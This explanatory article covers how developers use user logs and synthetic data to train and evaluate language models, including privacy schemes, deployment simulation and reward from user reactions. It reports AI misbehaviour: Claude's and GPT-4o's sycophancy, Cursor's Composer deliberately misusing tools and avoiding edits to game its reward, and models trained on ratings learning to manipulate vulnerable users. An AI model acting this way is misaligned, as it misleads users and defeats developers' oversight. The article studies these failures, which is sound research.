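Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. An automatic grader then checked for sycophancy, for instance by assessing whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

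Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, where Claude might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about 1,100 by its figures, or a third of all the sycophantic guidance in the sample.

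The team then looked for causes. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, so it can't explain most of the difference between topics. Anthropic thinks one-sided accounts also make it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

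Anthropic listed the ways people pushed back before Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to build synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution. The phone company could do the same with customers who reject a correct explanation of a roaming charge. Its generator could write new complaints in which the customer insists that an agent promised a refund, and a judge could check whether the assistant stays polite and accurate.

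Anthropic used the logs to find where Claude failed and concentrated the new data there, rather than matching the mix of users' conversations. Relationship guidance made up only about 0.7% of the conversations in the filtered sample, so a training set in proportion to use would have contained very little of it.

Anthropic tested the next models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies itself. This test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of guidance.

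Anthropic warns that it can't say how much of this improvement came from the synthetic data. Many things change between models, and it did not train a version of Opus 4.7 without the new data for comparison. The choice of test conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, a different model would probably do better on them even without special training. The study therefore explains well how to build such data but provides only weak evidence of how well it works.

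### Learning from text that nobody reads

Some developers don't want to collect users' text at all, especially emails and private messages. Generating synthetic versions doesn't by itself protect users' privacy, because a generator can memorise real messages and reproduce them almost word for word. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is private by nature a common and dangerous misconception.

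Differential privacy is a guarantee that the result of a computation would be almost equally likely whether or not it included any one person's data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

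A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an $\varepsilon$ below 1 strong and anything below 10 reasonable. The formal guarantee is weak near 10, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, but it describes the worst case, in which an attacker may already know everyone else's data. The researchers also recommend testing the finished data with realistic attacks.

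How well customers are protected also depends on what counts as "one person's data". If the phone company protected each message separately, a customer who gave the same account number in 20 messages could still be exposed. Protecting all of a customer's messages together is safer, but it needs more noise or more customers.

In 2025, Apple described a way to use this guarantee. To improve email summaries, it generates synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without looking at any real ones. It sends their embeddings to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a few of its user's recent emails, which never leave the device, and reports which synthetic message is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which messages are reported most often across all devices and can use them as training data, or vary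 them for another round, for example by changing tennis to football.

In a simplified version, 10,000 phones each compare four synthetic messages with their user's emails. To add noise, each phone reports its true answer only half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. If the tennis message is the true answer for 40% of phones, it gets about 32.5% of all reports, because 20% of all reports are true answers naming it and 12.5% are random picks that land on it. The company can subtract the 12.5% and double the rest to recover the 40%. It learns little about any one user, because a phone reports tennis 62.5% of the time if that is its true answer and 12.5% of the time if it isn't. The ratio of these two rates is 5, so $e^\varepsilon=5$ and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.6, with $\delta=0$.

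The same noise hides rare cases. If a message is the true answer for only 10 of the 10,000 phones, its share is 0.1%, but the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. For short image requests, Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it, and Apple says the protections for email are very similar. The method can therefore show which topics are common, but it would miss the few people who write about something dangerous.

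Apple's scheme resembles a family of methods called Private Evolution. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes how these methods work. Each real text counts as a vote for the nearest synthetic one, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and the noisy counts determine which texts the generator varies in the next round. The vote can only rank texts that the generator has already written. If all of the synthetic complaints are polite, an angry customer's message will count as a vote for the nearest polite one, and the company may never learn that its synthetic set lacks angry complaints.

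*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) summarises a different approach, which Google uses for its phone keyboard. A large model first selected web pages on subjects that people might discuss by phone and rewrote them as chats. Training the keyboard's small prediction model on this synthetic text instead of ordinary web text improved its next-word accuracy by 22.8% in relative terms. Google then trained the model further on users' own typing, using differential privacy and federated learning, in which each phone works out changes to the model and the text stays on the phone. After that step, the models that had started with synthetic text were only slightly more accurate than those that had started with web text, and Google still found the real typing critical.

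Such training is too demanding for phones when the model has billions of weights. Google therefore used the small private model to choose synthetic data for its large proofreading model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, had Gemini add grammatical errors to clean sentences and then correct them. They discarded about 40% of the results because the correction didn't match the original, and used a program to add typing slips to the rest.

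They then gave each clean sentence $y$ the weight

$$w(y)=0.01+1.99\,\sigma\big(40.64\,S_f(y)-30.44\,S_p(y)-1.59\big)$$

Here $S_p$ is the average log-probability per word from a small model trained on public web text, and $S_f$ is the same average after the model is privately trained on users' typing. A sentence gets a high weight if training on users' typing made it more probable. This is close to the earlier formula, since $\log w(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x)$. The researchers chose the numbers in the formula so that weighted test scores would predict how ten earlier models had performed with real users.

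About half of the synthetic sentences had a weight of at least 1, and the researchers used only those, along with the older data, in the last stage of training. In a live test, the new model improved on a model trained only on the older data by 2.47% to 7.18% on measures such as how often users accepted a correction. As with Huawei's result, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the new model was also trained on far more data.

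### How well past traffic predicts future use

All of these methods assume that future users will behave like recent ones. The best test of this assumption comes from OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which evaluates models before release and produces no training data. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A grader counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic and compares the two.

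The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. OpenAI also tried WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, so even old public conversations were a useful guide to current behaviour.

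*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of changing traffic by having GPT-5.4 answer both the previous model's conversations and its own. If the simulation had reproduced everything else perfectly, the largest prediction error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual prediction was wrong by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product closely enough.

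These results suggest that a log remains informative from one release to the next, but they are indirect evidence about the mix of conversations, because two different mixes can produce the same rate of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model also worked well, and the simulation did better in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better in 8 of those 11 categories.

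Williams and colleagues also found that rates of bad behaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when the next arrived. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think the most recent traffic would have given better predictions than the longer period they used. Developers who set weights from logs should therefore revise those weights regularly.

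Past traffic is a poor guide when the product changes. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of behaviour involving tools and long tasks than for other kinds. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and few people used models as agents when it was collected. If the phone company lets its assistant change customers' plans as well as explain them, last year's log will contain no examples of customers asking it to undo a change.

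### Training directly on users' reactions

A developer can also skip synthetic conversations and train on how real users react. The code editor company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. This fits the large gaps that Mehri and colleagues measured between simulated and real users.

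Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from people's work with it, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost fully on-policy. In live tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

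Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch, because people who are trying to finish their work will object.

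That argument is weaker when people like the trick. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

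OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the model's sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy then and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the problem came from the company's focus on short-term feedback.

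Other systems have shown milder forms of the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained partly to earn "love" reactions. People often gave these to friendly goodbyes, so the model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions were given moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they were given heavy weight. The heavily weighted model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

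A rise in the average rating can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to recognise and manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of the conversations would probably see little wrong.

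Meta gives users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, because the team found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. The team used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the product in week-long tests. Greater use is Meta's own aim, but it does not necessarily mean that users are better off.

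The one failure, version 12, came from fitting a reward too closely. Its answers beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on public users' conversations, as judged by Meta's reward model, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. Among people who used the product at all, use then fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Anthropic and OpenAI both started from users' reactions but used them differently. In Anthropic's study, reactions helped to find conversations in which Claude had given in to users, and a grader applied written principles to the new answers. OpenAI made users' ratings part of the reward. If a flattering answer earned a thumbs-up, Anthropic's grader could still count it as a failure, while OpenAI's reward would encourage more answers like it. Anthropic's method still depends on the grader, which may have its own biases.

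### When a set matches its users too closely

A log covers only people whose data the developer may use. OpenAI analysed conversations only from users who let it use their chats to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Apple collects trends only from people who have chosen to share analytics. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access, and Sheahan and Carroll note that they may have withheld their more sensitive questions.

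These limits protect users, but they can distort the weights. Suppose 1% of the phone company's customers are afraid of someone who may be reading their messages. If 20% of them let the company use their data, compared with 60% of other customers, they will make up only 0.34% of the log. Matching the synthetic set to the log would give them about a third of their true share. Using ratings narrows the sample further, and customers who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

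Matching even a perfect log of real use would give too little weight to rare dangers. For example, the company might have written 500 of its 10,000 synthetic conversations about frightened customers because a bad answer to one could get someone hurt. If such conversations make up one in 1,000 of the real ones, the formula gives each of the 500 a weight of $0.001/0.05=0.02$. Together they would count as only ten, and the assistant might lose the skill they were written to teach. As the experiments with advice and fictional scenarios showed, data can also be useful without resembling real use.

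The company can avoid this by choosing a target mix $r(x)$ and setting the weights to $r(x)/q(x)$. The target can match the log's proportions for ordinary requests but keep a minimum share for dangerous ones. Meta applies similar limits when it selects users' conversations for training. At least 10% of its examples must come from the start of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3%.

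The users' true mix is still the right one for measuring how often a model fails in practice. OpenAI's simulation could not reliably measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations in which rare failures are likely, then correcting the result for the extra sampling. The phone company could test its assistant on 500 messages from frightened customers, then use such messages' true share of its traffic to estimate how many customers a month would get a dangerous answer.
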